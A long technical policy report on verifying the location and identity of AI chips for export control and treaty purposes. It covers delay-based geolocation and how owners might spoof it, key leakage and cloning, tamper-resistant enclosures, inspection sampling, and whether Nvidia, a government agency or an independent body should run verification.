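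Methods that calculate a chip's most likely position are easier to manipulate than the simple distance limits. The owner can delay the answers to some landmarks more than others, which moves the estimate toward a false location. According to IAPS, researchers showed in 2010 that such attacks could shift an estimate by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. This doesn't work against the distance limits because added delay can only enlarge the circles, so the chip's true position stays inside all of them.

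Fast private links can also make a verifier underestimate how far away a chip is. Internet traffic usually travels much more slowly than light in fibre, because it takes indirect routes and waits in routers. A verifier can therefore draw smaller circles by measuring how fast traffic normally travels in a region. If it finds an effective speed of 100 kilometres per millisecond, and messages take 5 milliseconds each way, it concludes that the chip is within 500 kilometres. But if the owner uses a direct fibre link, the chip could be up to 1,000 kilometres away.

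Companies rent out unused cables, called dark fibre, that can provide such links. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a line from Kaliningrad to Gdańsk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, and thought that a government or a determined smuggler could arrange one without much trouble. In a later implementation outline, IAPS was more optimistic, arguing that such attacks require significant resources and risk detection by other means, such as tracing the route of the traffic. The earlier assessment seems more realistic for large operations. A thousand AI chips cost tens of millions of dollars, so even $117,000 a month would be a minor expense. The verifier could use measured internet speeds to find suspicious chips, and rely on the physical limit to prove where a chip cannot be.

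The owner can also make a chip look closer by taking over a landmark and reporting false times. IAPS cites research in which controlling a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 kilometres. Landmarks inside a suspected country would give the most precise results, but they would be the easiest for that country's agents to reach. A verifier can reduce the risk by requiring several landmarks, run from different places, to support the same conclusion.

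### Honest chips that answer too slowly

Internet traffic can take long detours. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that went through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. It covered 11,050 kilometres, although the cities are about 7,500 kilometres apart. Between Seoul and Shanghai, IAPS found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is. A round trip of 356 milliseconds shows only that the two ends are within 35,600 kilometres of each other. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so this measurement cannot rule out any location.

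Honest chips may therefore fail often. After experimenting with real delays, IAPS thought they might fail more than half the time under the strict limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum.

Repeating the measurement reduces the effect of congestion. In the IAPS outline, each landmark typically sends 20 pings, which are short messages that call for an immediate reply, and uses the shortest round trip. That one is closest to the true travel time because congestion can only add delay. The outline also recommends comparing results over hours or days and flagging a chip only if it consistently looks suspicious.

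Repeating the test won't help if the connection's only route is indirect. The verifier would need a landmark closer to the site or a better connection to the owner's internet provider. Chips at one site normally share a connection, so a bad route could make 50,000 of them fail at once, but this would require only one investigation.

Limits based on typical internet speeds can also cause errors. The method that IAPS recommends measures delays between landmarks and fits a curve of distance against delay that lies above about 95 percent of the measurements. The curve gives the largest distance the verifier will consider for each delay. About 5 percent of honest connections are faster than the curve allows, and the circles drawn from them will wrongly exclude the chip's true position. With ten landmarks, if these errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong circle would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰,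 or about 40 percent. The verifier therefore needs a method that tolerates a few circles that are inconsistent with the rest.

### The computer that carries the message

A GPU usually relies on a CPU to carry its messages, but the CPU must not be able to create them itself. If the CPU held the GPU's signing key, the owner could keep the CPU in Singapore and send the GPU to Shanghai. The CPU would answer every challenge on time, so the landmark would measure the distance to the CPU instead of the GPU.

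The same applies to session keys. If the chip attests once and then hands the session key to the CPU, the CPU can answer all the timed messages itself, so the key has to stay in the GPU or in a security module attached to it. The GPU must also answer during the timed exchange, because a signature that arrives a minute later doesn't show how close the GPU is unless it covers a value that only the GPU could have returned in time, as in the Brands and Chaum protocol.

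A landmark could look for a relay behind the CPU by comparing the delay of an ordinary ping, which the CPU answers, with that of a challenge that only the GPU can answer. Both travel over the same network to the CPU, so congestion affects them similarly. If the GPU's answer takes 40 milliseconds longer and signing accounts for 3, the remaining 37 suggests a relay. However, the owner controls the CPU and could hide the difference by delaying its ping replies by 37 milliseconds. The comparison can expose a careless owner, but only the total delay gives a limit that the owner can't manipulate.

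Some newer products put a CPU and GPU in one unit. IAPS notes that this limits how far apart they can be. For older servers, the verifier has to count everything between the landmark and the GPU as part of the distance.

### Tests on real hardware

Researchers have built a basic prototype of timed location checks for the H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the prototype's landmarks were servers on Google Cloud Run, a commercial service. The prototype shows that an existing chip can take part in such checks and that a verifier can rent landmarks instead of building them. Neither account gives the prototype's accuracy or describes an attempt to deceive it.

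Nvidia has also developed location software, which Avellar and Grunewald expect to appear first on Blackwell chips. It estimates a chip's location from the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official said it would be about as accurate as other internet-based services, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. Nvidia now requires cloud operators outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence verification software, according to Udinmwen (2026), *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Because the customer installs the location software on its own computers, a verifier that distrusted the customer would want the GPU itself to authenticate each timed response.

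Studies of ordinary computers indicate what accuracy to expect. IAPS cites VerLoc, a 2022 system that located machines in Europe to within about 100 kilometres using 80 landmarks. BFT-PoLoc, from 2024, achieved similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks, and according to IAPS it stays accurate even if some of them are compromised or unreliable. VerLoc's 100 kilometres is a median error, so up to half of its estimates could have been worse. A verifier near a border would need to know how large the worst errors were.

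Alpay and Alpay tested the method on rented GPUs in June 2026. They used landmarks from RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices in homes, offices and data centres, and checked whether the results excluded false locations around the world.

| Machine | Landmarks used | Smallest circle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented machine in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Excluded nine false locations but not Reykjavik |
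| B200 server | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the claimed site; excluded all 11 false locations |
| V100 server | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the claimed site; excluded all 11 false locations |

The difference between the last two tests came mainly from how close the nearest landmark was. One landmark received an answer from the B200 in 0.79 milliseconds, which gives the limit of 79 kilometres. The V100 had no landmark that close, and a similar number of distant ones did not compensate. Alpay and Alpay also had to discard a landmark whose reported delay was impossibly short for its registered location, which was probably wrong. A verifier therefore needs to check where its own landmarks are.

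These tests measured accuracy with providers who had no known reason to cheat. They don't show that the method can detect a relay, because the landmarks timed replies from the host computer's network connection, not from the GPU. Alpay and Alpay argue that their GPU fingerprint solves this problem, since a proxy could not reproduce the fingerprint of the registered GPU. But the fingerprint is not part of the timed reply. An owner could leave a server at the declared site to answer the landmarks and forward the fingerprinting program to the genuine GPU in another country, and both the timing and the fingerprint would look correct.

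### The cost of a landmark network

Estimates of the cost have risen since 2024, but remain low compared with the price of the chips.

| Estimate | Landmarks | Yearly cost of each | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS, 2024 | Several dozen at most | $2,000–6,500 | $1,500–3,000 to set up each server |
| Later IAPS figures, reported by Transformer | 100–500 | About $25,000 | Firmware update, under $1 million |

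The later figures come to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, the same range that Avellar and Grunewald give. Spread over a million chips, that would be at most $12.50 per chip a year. AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and that a network concentrated around countries where the smuggling risk is high could be smaller.

*Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". It recommends timed checks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. One of its authors, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner that the team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed checks.

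That is a strong result for routine monitoring, but a simulation depends on its assumptions about how smugglers behave, and CSET itself warns that the shortcomings of timed checks have received too little attention. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, one shortcoming is that a chip can't answer until somebody has installed it and connected it to a network. Smugglers could divert it during shipping or storage, and the verifier would learn only that it had never reported. Timing also fails if the owner copies the chip's key into a decoy at the declared site, because the decoy's answers do come from there.

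### Matching a GPU to its host

If the GPU itself answers the landmark, the verifier doesn't need to know which CPU carried the message. But some systems also depend on evidence from the CPU, which might, for example, run a confidential virtual machine with software that monitors the GPU's work. The CPU and the GPU each produce a signed report, and an owner could combine a report from an approved CPU in one building with a report from a GPU in another.

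Putting the same nonce in both reports doesn't prevent this, because the owner can send it to both machines. A stronger method links the reports:

1. The verifier sends a nonce to the protected software on the CPU.
2. The software agrees on a session key with the GPU and asks it for a report that contains the nonce and a hash of the key exchange.
3. The software checks the GPU's report and includes a hash of it in the CPU's own report.
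4. The verifier checks both reports and confirms that the hashes match.

This proves that the protected software is communicating with that particular GPU, but not that the two are in the same machine, because the owner could relay their encrypted messages over a longer cable.

The CPU's protected software could measure its distance to the GPU the way a landmark does. Inside a server, a message takes less than a microsecond to reach the GPU, and a signal in fibre covers 200 metres in a microsecond. If the GPU's response time varied by 10 microseconds, the software could show that the GPU was within about a kilometre. That would rule out a GPU in another country, but it would not prove that the CPU and GPU are in the same server. The software would need a timer that the owner could not slow down.

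*Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses the related problem that a remote user cannot tell whether a confidential virtual machine is running in the expected data centre or relaying its attestation from somewhere else. It links the virtual machine's attestation to a security module in the host computer to show that both come from the same physical machine. A designer would need to add a similar link to the GPU.

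A verifier can also check a cloud company's own records. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* shows customers how to look up the identity of a host processor in Google's registry and confirm that it belongs to their rented virtual machine. This check requires no timing measurements and gives a definite answer, but the customer has to trust Google's registry, so it would be much less useful to a verifier that suspected the cloud company itself.

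Machines could instead check that they are still near each other. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that do this regularly without reporting where they are. The check would detect a smuggler removing one server from its group, but not one moving the whole group together. To cover that case, a verifier could place a landmark (a machine whose location it knows) in the same building and require the group to stay within a short distance of it. The verifier would also have to stop the owner from moving or tampering with the landmark.

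## What happens when a device key leaks

Every protocol described so far assumes that the owner cannot read the chip's device key. An owner who can read it could copy it into a cheap server, leave that server at the declared site and run the chip somewhere else. The server would sign with the right key, include the verifier's nonce and answer from the declared site, so it would pass the signature, freshness and delay checks. The owner could also make it report any firmware and any counter reading.

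People with physical access to commercial processors have recovered secret keys from them. Nvidia provides attestation as part of Confidential Computing, a set of features that protects a customer's data from the company running the server. Tee and Happel, citing Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), say the design is not meant to resist advanced physical attacks. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a set of technical notes, lists opening the chip's package and probing the memory inside among the excluded attacks. Tee and Happel argue that an adversary could extract a GPU's key, but they don't claim that anyone has done so.

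A stolen key helps an owner hide a chip only if the chip still works after the theft; otherwise the owner has the chip's identity but no working chip to hide. The number of keys needed depends on the owner's aim. Aarne and Petrie point out that secretly developing a large model would require compromising many chips, whereas a few might be enough to fine-tune or run one against the rules. If approved chips hold an encrypted model, compromising a single chip may be enough to extract the model, and that chip would not need to survive.

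### One chip's key, a shared key and a signing key

The damage depends on how many chips the stolen key covers. Suppose that a manufacturer has sold 500,000 chips of one model.

| Stolen key | What the thief can do | Who suffers if the verifier revokes it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip's device key | Impersonate that chip | The owner of that chip | Replace the chip |
| A device key shared by the whole model | Impersonate all 500,000 chips | Every owner of that model | Replace all 500,000 chips |
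| The manufacturer's key for signing certificates | Certify any number of invented chips | Every owner whose certificate depends on that key | Sign new certificates for the existing chips |

If each chip has its own key, an attacker has to repeat the attack for every chip. Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for a highly capable state, to attack thousands of chips this way. If the chips share a key, the attacker needs to open only one, even if doing so destroys it. A manufacturer should therefore never use a shared key to identify chips, however much factory time it saves.

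A stolen certificate-signing key has the widest reach, but the repair doesn't require new hardware, because the chips' own keys are still secret.

Manufacturers also have keys for signing each chip model's firmware. A thief with one of these keys could get altered firmware past secure boot on every chip of that model. But the altered firmware's unfamiliar hash would still appear in the chips' attestation reports, so the thief would also have to sign false reference values to hide the change. The manufacturer should therefore sign reference values with a separate key.

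O'Gara and colleagues suggest limiting the reach of an attack by varying the chips' security designs. If a fleet used four designs in equal numbers, a method that worked on only one would affect a quarter of the chips. But the manufacturer would have to test four designs instead of one, and might test each less thoroughly. Replacing chips every two or three years also helps if each new generation fixes the weaknesses of the last.

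### Noticing a clone

A clone is a second machine that answers with a registered chip's key. The simplest sign of a clone is the same identity appearing in two places at the same time. Suppose a landmark in Singapore and another in Frankfurt each challenge chip 41 at noon, and both receive a valid answer within 4 milliseconds. At fibre speed, each answer came from within 400 kilometres of its landmark. The cities are about 10,000 kilometres apart, so two machines must have the key.

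Report numbers can also reveal a clone. Suppose a thief copies the key after the chip has sent report 500, and the chip then sends reports 501 and 502. If the clone sends report 501, the verifier rejects it because that number has already been used. If the clone sends report 503, the verifier accepts it but then rejects the genuine chip's report 503. In both cases the verifier learns that a clone probably exists, but not which machine is the clone.

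These checks work when a thief has copied an honest owner's chip or a dishonest reseller has sold several devices with the same identity. An owner who cloned its own chip can evade them by keeping the hidden chip from responding and letting only the decoy respond.

A compute counter inside the chip could expose this owner at an inspection. An H100 that averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second performs about 10²¹ in a month. If the decoy has reported the chip as idle for that month, the chip's counter will be about 10²¹ higher than the last reported count. This works only if the inspector reads the counter directly from the chip and the owner has been unable to change it. Reading a key and rewriting a counter are different tasks, so a chip that fails to protect its key may still protect its counter.

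Hardware fingerprints could also distinguish a decoy from the chip, if they prove hard to simulate.

### Revoking a key without punishing its owner

The verifier can revoke a cloned identity through OCSP or by changing its status in the registry. This stops both the clone and the genuine chip. The genuine chip's owner may have done nothing wrong, since a thief could have copied the key while the chip was in a warehouse or a repair shop.

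A fairer procedure would begin with suspension, in which the verifier stops accepting the chip's reports as evidence but lets the owner keep using it. The owner would then have a few days to present the chip for a direct test. If the chip is present and undamaged, the owner could keep running it under physical supervision until a replacement arrives. If the owner can't produce the chip, the verifier would revoke its identity and investigate.

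The chip can't simply receive a new identity, because its device key is permanent. A manufacturer could put a spare key in the fuses, but someone who read one key could probably read the other.

Replacing one chip might cost $30,000, so replacing 500,000 chips that share a leaked key would cost $15 billion, and no factory could make that many quickly. A verifier would therefore be under great pressure to keep accepting a key it knew was compromised. Owners who had to pay for replacements would also have a reason not to report a leak, so the manufacturer or a common fund should pay when the owner is not at fault.

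The verifier must also decide which old reports to distrust. If nobody knows when the key leaked, every report since the last physical inspection is doubtful. If inspectors examined a chip in March and found in September that it had been cloned, six months of reports are in doubt. Quarterly inspections would reduce that to at most three months.

### Recovering with patched firmware

Recovery is much easier if the thief has only the attestation key, or the derived secret used to generate it, and not the device key. A firmware bug could leak either one without a physical attack. A patch then gives each chip a new attestation key, and the verifier announces a date after which it will reject the old firmware version.

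Until the deadline, the thief can sign convincing reports from the old version. An early deadline shortens this period but could force honest owners to interrupt training runs that last for weeks. The verifier could let these runs finish, but treat reports from unpatched chips as weaker evidence and inspect those chips more often.

The patch doesn't help if the device key leaked too, and the reports would look the same whether or not it did. The verifier therefore has to judge from how the leak happened. A patch is the right response to a known firmware bug that never exposed the device key, but a broken seal or an opened package is a reason to treat the device key as lost.

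Regular firmware updates would limit how long a stolen attestation key stayed useful, even if nobody noticed the theft. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a chip that would have to install new firmware at intervals, for example every three months, or stop working. Several parties would have to sign each update. A key stolen from one version would be useful for about three months, provided the verifier stopped accepting each old version.

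However, the same proposal lets owners return to a permanently approved basic version, so that nobody can use updates to impose ever stricter rules. A stolen attestation key for that version would never expire. The verifier could limit the damage by accepting the basic version only from chips whose owners had openly chosen it and by inspecting those chips more often.

### Enclosures that record or resist an intrusion

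O'Gara and colleagues distinguish tamper-evident enclosures, which only leave a mark for an inspector to find, from tamper-respondent ones, which detect an intrusion and react, for instance by deleting the keys.

The proposals for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG) rely mainly on the second kind. Each AI chip would share an enclosure with its memory and a separate guarantee processor, which would monitor the data going in and out and sign claims about the chip's work. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the system described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) wipes the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs the claims. It can also disable the AI chip permanently by blowing many microscopic fuses.

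Wiping the key prevents cloning, but it may leave the intruder with a working chip that the guarantee processor no longer controls. The verifier would notice only that the chip had stopped responding. Disabling the chip also stops the intruder from using it, but a false alarm would then destroy expensive hardware.

Petrie and colleagues describe several ways to detect an intrusion. A fine conductor can run back and forth around the enclosure while sensors measure the conductor's electrical properties, which change if someone breaks through. A battery keeps the sensors running when the main power is off, and if the battery fails too, the enclosure responds as though someone had opened it. Such enclosures have protected cryptographic processors for more than 20 years. IBM and Private Machines sell devices certified at the highest level of FIPS 140-3, the US government's security standard for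 cryptographic hardware.

AI chips produce much more heat than those devices. Petrie and colleagues calculate what would happen if a 700-watt chip had to lose its heat through two centimetres of solid copper. The temperature difference across the copper is

ΔT = qL / (kA),

where q is the power, L the thickness, k the thermal conductivity of copper and A the area of the chip. With an area of 820 square millimetres, ΔT is about 42 °C, so the chip would run at about 62 °C if the outside of the copper stayed at 20 °C. That is an acceptable temperature for a GPU. The calculation assumes good contact between the chip and the copper, and the outer surface needs powerful cooling to stay at 20 °C. Another option is to circulate liquid inside the enclosure and pass the heat to a second liquid circuit at its wall.

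Putting several GPUs in one enclosure would make the engineering easier but complicate repairs. At the GPU replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year mentioned earlier, about 3.5 percent of eight-GPU enclosures would need opening every year. Each opening requires someone the verifier trusts. An attacker who defeated one enclosure would also gain access to all eight GPUs.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms could disrupt a large cluster. If each enclosure raised one false alarm every hundred years, a fleet of 100,000 separately enclosed chips would have about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. If every alarm destroyed a $30,000 chip, the owner would lose $30 million a year. Petrie and colleagues add that nobody should be able to trigger the response deliberately across many chips, since an enemy could use this to disable a country's data centres.

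According to Petrie and colleagues, the public literature suggests that the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat, but it is unclear whether a state could defeat one, or at what cost per chip. Tamper-evident enclosures could probably reach production sooner, because they may need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. But they help only if the verifier can wait until an inspection to discover a violation.

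### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors don't need to examine every enclosure, and the formula for auditing a registry applies here too. If a fraction p of the chips in a large fleet show signs of tampering, a random sample of n chips has at least a 95 percent chance of including one of them when

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For a tampering rate of 1 percent, this gives n ≥ 298.1, so inspectors must examine 299 chips.

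| Tampering rate | Tampered chips in a fleet of one million | Chips to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29,956 |

The sample size depends on the tampering rate inspectors want to detect, not on the size of the fleet. About 300 inspections are enough to detect 1 percent tampering among 100,000 chips or among a million. But 1 percent of a million is 10,000 chips, enough for a substantial secret project. A treaty should therefore set a tolerable number of tampered chips, from which inspectors can calculate the rate. Detecting 1,000 tampered chips in a fleet of a million would take about 3,000 inspections.

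These figures hold only if an inspector always recognises tampering. If inspectors notice only half of the tampered chips they examine, they need 598 inspections instead of 299 for the 1 percent rate. Cutting a chip open would be more reliable than looking at its seal, but it would destroy the chip. Destroying 299 chips at $30,000 each would cost about $9 million, or 0.3 percent of the value of a fleet of 100,000.

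The owner must not know in advance which chips will be inspected, or be able to swap in an untouched chip afterwards. Inspectors could choose positions in the racks on arrival, seal those servers at once and then compare the chips with the registry. They would miss a hidden chip whose decoy answers only over the network, unless they also chose identities from the registry and asked to see the matching chips.

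Aarne and Petrie also suggest sampling in the factory, by thoroughly testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices and imaging some chips in detail to compare them with the approved design. If an attacker slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of testing at least one would be 63 percent, but it would fall to about 10 percent if there were only 100. They therefore propose assigning chips to customers at random as well, so that whoever compromised a batch could not predictably buy it.

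### When the manufacturer is the suspect

A government could get device keys without opening any chips if a cooperative manufacturer had kept copies. It could then load the keys into decoys and move the real chips. Inspectors might check every remaining enclosure and find no damage. Ansari considers a backdoor added during design or production a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, because it can affect an entire production run.

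Generating the key inside the chip would not remove the suspicion. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, including the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. If a chip made its device key with a weakened generator, someone who knew the weakness could predict the key even if it never left the chip.

Suppose a company in country A supplies AI chips to both A and country B. A can have some confidence in reports from B's chips, as long as B has not extracted their keys. B has much less reason to trust reports from A's chips, because A's government might have copies of the keys. B may also worry that its own chips contain a hidden way to spy on them or switch them off. Attestation by a single country's chips therefore favours the country that makes them, and a treaty between rivals would need a more balanced arrangement.

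### Chips that both sides can trust

Aarne and Petrie consider three ways to produce security hardware that rival states could both accept. The states could review an existing design, develop a new one together, or combine parts from each side.

A joint review is the quickest option, and open-source projects such as OpenTitan provide a starting point. Engineers from both sides could ask for a justification of every design choice, which would make it harder to hide a weakness. Aarne and Petrie think this would work better for firmware and processor logic than for enclosures, which are less suited to mathematical proof, so they see a stronger case for designing a new enclosure together.

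If the states can't cooperate that closely, each device could contain two security processors, one from each side, built to the same specification. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Neither side could then exploit a backdoor in its own processor without causing a mismatch with the other. The part that compares the outputs would still need an enclosure that both sides trusted, perhaps two nested enclosures, one from each side. Aarne and Petrie suggest that raising the cost of security from, say, 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price would not rule this out.

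Each side could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, and would then have a strong reason to make them hard to defeat. Aarne and Petrie would not have each side build the other's guarantee processor, because a deliberate flaw in its licensing system might let the builder restrict the other side's chips.

A trusted design is useful only if the factory follows it. Aarne and Petrie propose permanent representatives from each major bloc, cameras, and independent tests at randomly chosen facilities. Factory machines might also require an international representative's authorisation before producing a different design.

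All this effort allows the chip itself to report on its work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) rates security features built into AI chips as offering the most transparency into how the chips are used. But it also lists untrusted suppliers as a severe problem and notes that states may need to replace insecure chips. Checking whether a scanned chip matches its published design is still an open research problem.

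### Verification without trusted chips

Some researchers argue that rival states should not try to build complex chips they both trust. Proving that a chip contains no hidden weakness is extremely hard. Arms-control researchers have tried for about three decades to develop mutually trusted electronics for nuclear inspections, and have succeeded only with very simple devices. New AI hardware also takes years to reach data centres, and an agreement might be needed sooner.

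Their alternative is to watch the traffic around the chips, and let each side rely on its own equipment to analyse it:

1. Optical splitters copy the data entering and leaving a group of AI servers. They contain no computer, so both sides can inspect them.
2. The verifier's device hashes the copied data and sends only the hashes out of the building. The owner receives a copy of this output and checks that it contains nothing else.
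3. The verifier later chooses some of the hashes at random, and the owner supplies the matching data to an isolated auditing room on the site.
4. Each side's computers rerun the work and check whether it followed the rules. Only the agreed result leaves the room.

The AI chip's device key plays no part in this process, so the owner would gain nothing by extracting it. A secret copy at the factory would be just as useless. The verifier could also install the equipment around existing chips. Baker and colleagues describe similar network taps as a separate layer of verification that states could add to existing hardware, although the strongest versions would need redesigned equipment next to the chips.

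The method needs people on site instead of trusted chips. Cameras, sensors or guards must protect the taps and ensure that no other cable or radio link carries data past them. The auditing computers must also reproduce the owner's calculations exactly, which requires careful records because AI software can give slightly different results when the order of arithmetic changes. Baker and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to prove from network data that a cluster ran only its declared work.

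The taps would not reveal a secret data centre full of unregistered chips either, so both approaches depend on factory oversight and an accurate count of chips.

Taps and physical inspection seem a better foundation than attestation for rivals that need an agreement soon, because existing chips were not built to satisfy a hostile government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly argues that greater physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. Attestation could still help inspectors keep track of chips between visits, as long as a valid answer never exempted a chip from inspection.

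## Who registers the keys and runs the verifier

Nvidia does almost all of the key registration and verification for its own GPUs. It certifies the device keys, publishes the reference values and runs a service that checks the attestation reports. This is convenient for customers who already trust Nvidia. But a regulator who wants to know where Nvidia's customers have put their chips, or a government checking a rival's chips, has reason to want another party involved.

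### Nvidia's attestation service and Intel's

Nvidia offers three attestation services:

- The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) checks a GPU's report and returns a signed result.
- The Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service supplies the firmware measurements that a good report should match.
- The OCSP service gives the current status of each certificate.

In the vocabulary of RFC 9334, Nvidia is therefore the Endorser, the Reference Value Provider and the Verifier.

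Intel runs a verification service of its own, Intel Trust Authority, which can check a server's CPU and its GPUs together. Intel calls this composite attestation:

1. Intel's client software collects a report from the protected virtual machine on the CPU and, through Nvidia's driver, a report from each of up to eight GPUs.
2. Intel's service checks the CPU's report itself.
3. It forwards the GPU reports to NRAS.
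4. NRAS checks them and returns a signed token with the results.
5. Intel's service checks the certificate behind Nvidia's token, copies the token into its own and signs the whole.

Intel signs the final token, but only Nvidia's service, NRAS, has checked the GPUs. If NRAS passed a GPU that should have failed, whether by mistake or on purpose, Intel's token would repeat the false result. If NRAS is unavailable, Intel's service returns no token. Intel's optional local verifier reduces the dependence on NRAS by checking the GPU's report itself, but it still gets its reference values and certificate statuses through NRAS.

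Intel's sample token for two Blackwell GPUs lists each one's model, unique device number, driver version and firmware version. It also records that secure boot is on and debugging is off. It has no field for the GPU's owner, its site or the amount of computing it has done. An export-control agency with this token would learn that the GPUs were genuine and running approved firmware. The agency would need to look up the device numbers in a chip registry to find out whether the right company had the GPUs.

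### What Fleet Intelligence reports

Nvidia also has software that reports on whole data centres. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for customers to monitor their own GPUs. The customer installs a small program called an agent on each server. According to Nvidia, the agent sends information to an online portal, where the customer can see its GPUs grouped by location and receive warnings about errors, high temperatures or unusual power consumption. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* divides the information into a description of each machine, which the agent sends once and then resends after any change, and a regular stream of readings from Nvidia's management software.

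Fleet Intelligence uses device keys only for attestation. It can attest Blackwell and newer GPUs, which sign reports about their firmware. On Hopper GPUs such as the H100 and H200, its agent works without attestation. For all GPUs, temperature and power readings come through software on the customer's server.

This difference matters if the customer is dishonest. The customer fully controls the server and could replace the agent with a program that describes 1,000 healthy H100s in Singapore, even if those GPUs didn't exist. For Blackwell GPUs, the program would also have to supply signed reports, so the customer would need access to 1,000 genuine GPUs, although they could be in another country.

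EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence judges location from the server's data and from communication delays. If the server's software answers the timed messages, the delay gives a maximum distance to the server, not to the GPU. The results are approximate even when customers are honest. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's figure of about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is easily accurate enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but barely enough to distinguish Seoul from North Korea, 40 kilometres away.

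### From a customer's tool to a condition of sale

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence software. The software will verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS, the US export-control agency, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date.

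Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites after shipment. For comparison, Tavenner cites an estimate that 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The new requirement also does not cover buyers that are not cloud companies. Smugglers often work through a shell company or a distributor in a third country, which can relabel the chips and disappear before anyone installs the software agent.

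Honest cloud companies have a commercial reason to cooperate. In November 2026, BIS began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the rules were "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed background checks. He said his company would gladly promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval.

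### Manufacturer, government or independent body

A regulator could let Nvidia keep running the verifier, give the job to a government agency, or appoint an independent body. Each option has different weaknesses.

| | Manufacturer | Government agency | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | May lose sales by reporting its own customers | May use the data for intelligence or trade policy | Depends on who pays and appoints it |
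| Access to sales records | Knows its direct buyers, but often not who buys from resellers | Has licence applications and export filings | Has none unless the law makes others supply them |
| Ability to forge | Can certify false keys and approve false firmware | Can announce a false result, but cannot sign as a chip | Can announce a false result, but cannot sign as a chip |
| Acceptability abroad | Familiar to customers, but subject to its home government | Poor among rival governments | Best if several governments supervise it |

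Nvidia's conflict of interest is already a political issue. US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, was involved in smuggling them to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that senators asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whether he had knowingly helped divert chips to China. Huang has long argued for looser export controls, and Nvidia led the lobbying that removed an earlier export measure from the 2025 defence bill.

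Nvidia is hiring a chief compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board. Its chief security officer will report directly to Huang. These changes give compliance more influence inside the company, but the people who check customers will still answer to Huang, who is also responsible for selling to them.

A government agency doesn't lose money when it finds a smuggled chip. But BIS has very few staff for the number of companies it oversees, according to Transformer. Running a worldwide network of landmark servers would also be new to it, and foreign customers would be connecting their data centres to a branch of the US government.

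Forgery is the easiest of these problems to limit. An operator that holds only the chips' public keys cannot forge their answers, but it can still sign a token that records a pass for a chip that failed. The scheme should therefore require the operator to keep the original signed reports so that an auditor can repeat the check. At four kilobytes per report, daily reports from 100,000 chips would total about 146 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. An operator could also hide a failure by deleting the report. A second body that occasionally sent its own challenges might catch this.

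The manufacturer has to take part in registration because it has the chip first and knows which keys it certified, but it doesn't have to check the chip's answers. Separating these jobs seems worthwhile even for domestic export controls, since a company that registered a false key would then have to get it accepted by a verifier it did not control.

### CSET's proposal for a certified third party

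CSET reached a similar conclusion in a September 2026 study that compared ways of locating chips by verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. A central system of timed checks, with physical inspections to investigate suspicious results, came out ahead of inventory software, video inspections, inspections by mail and other methods of geolocation. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that collect the reports.

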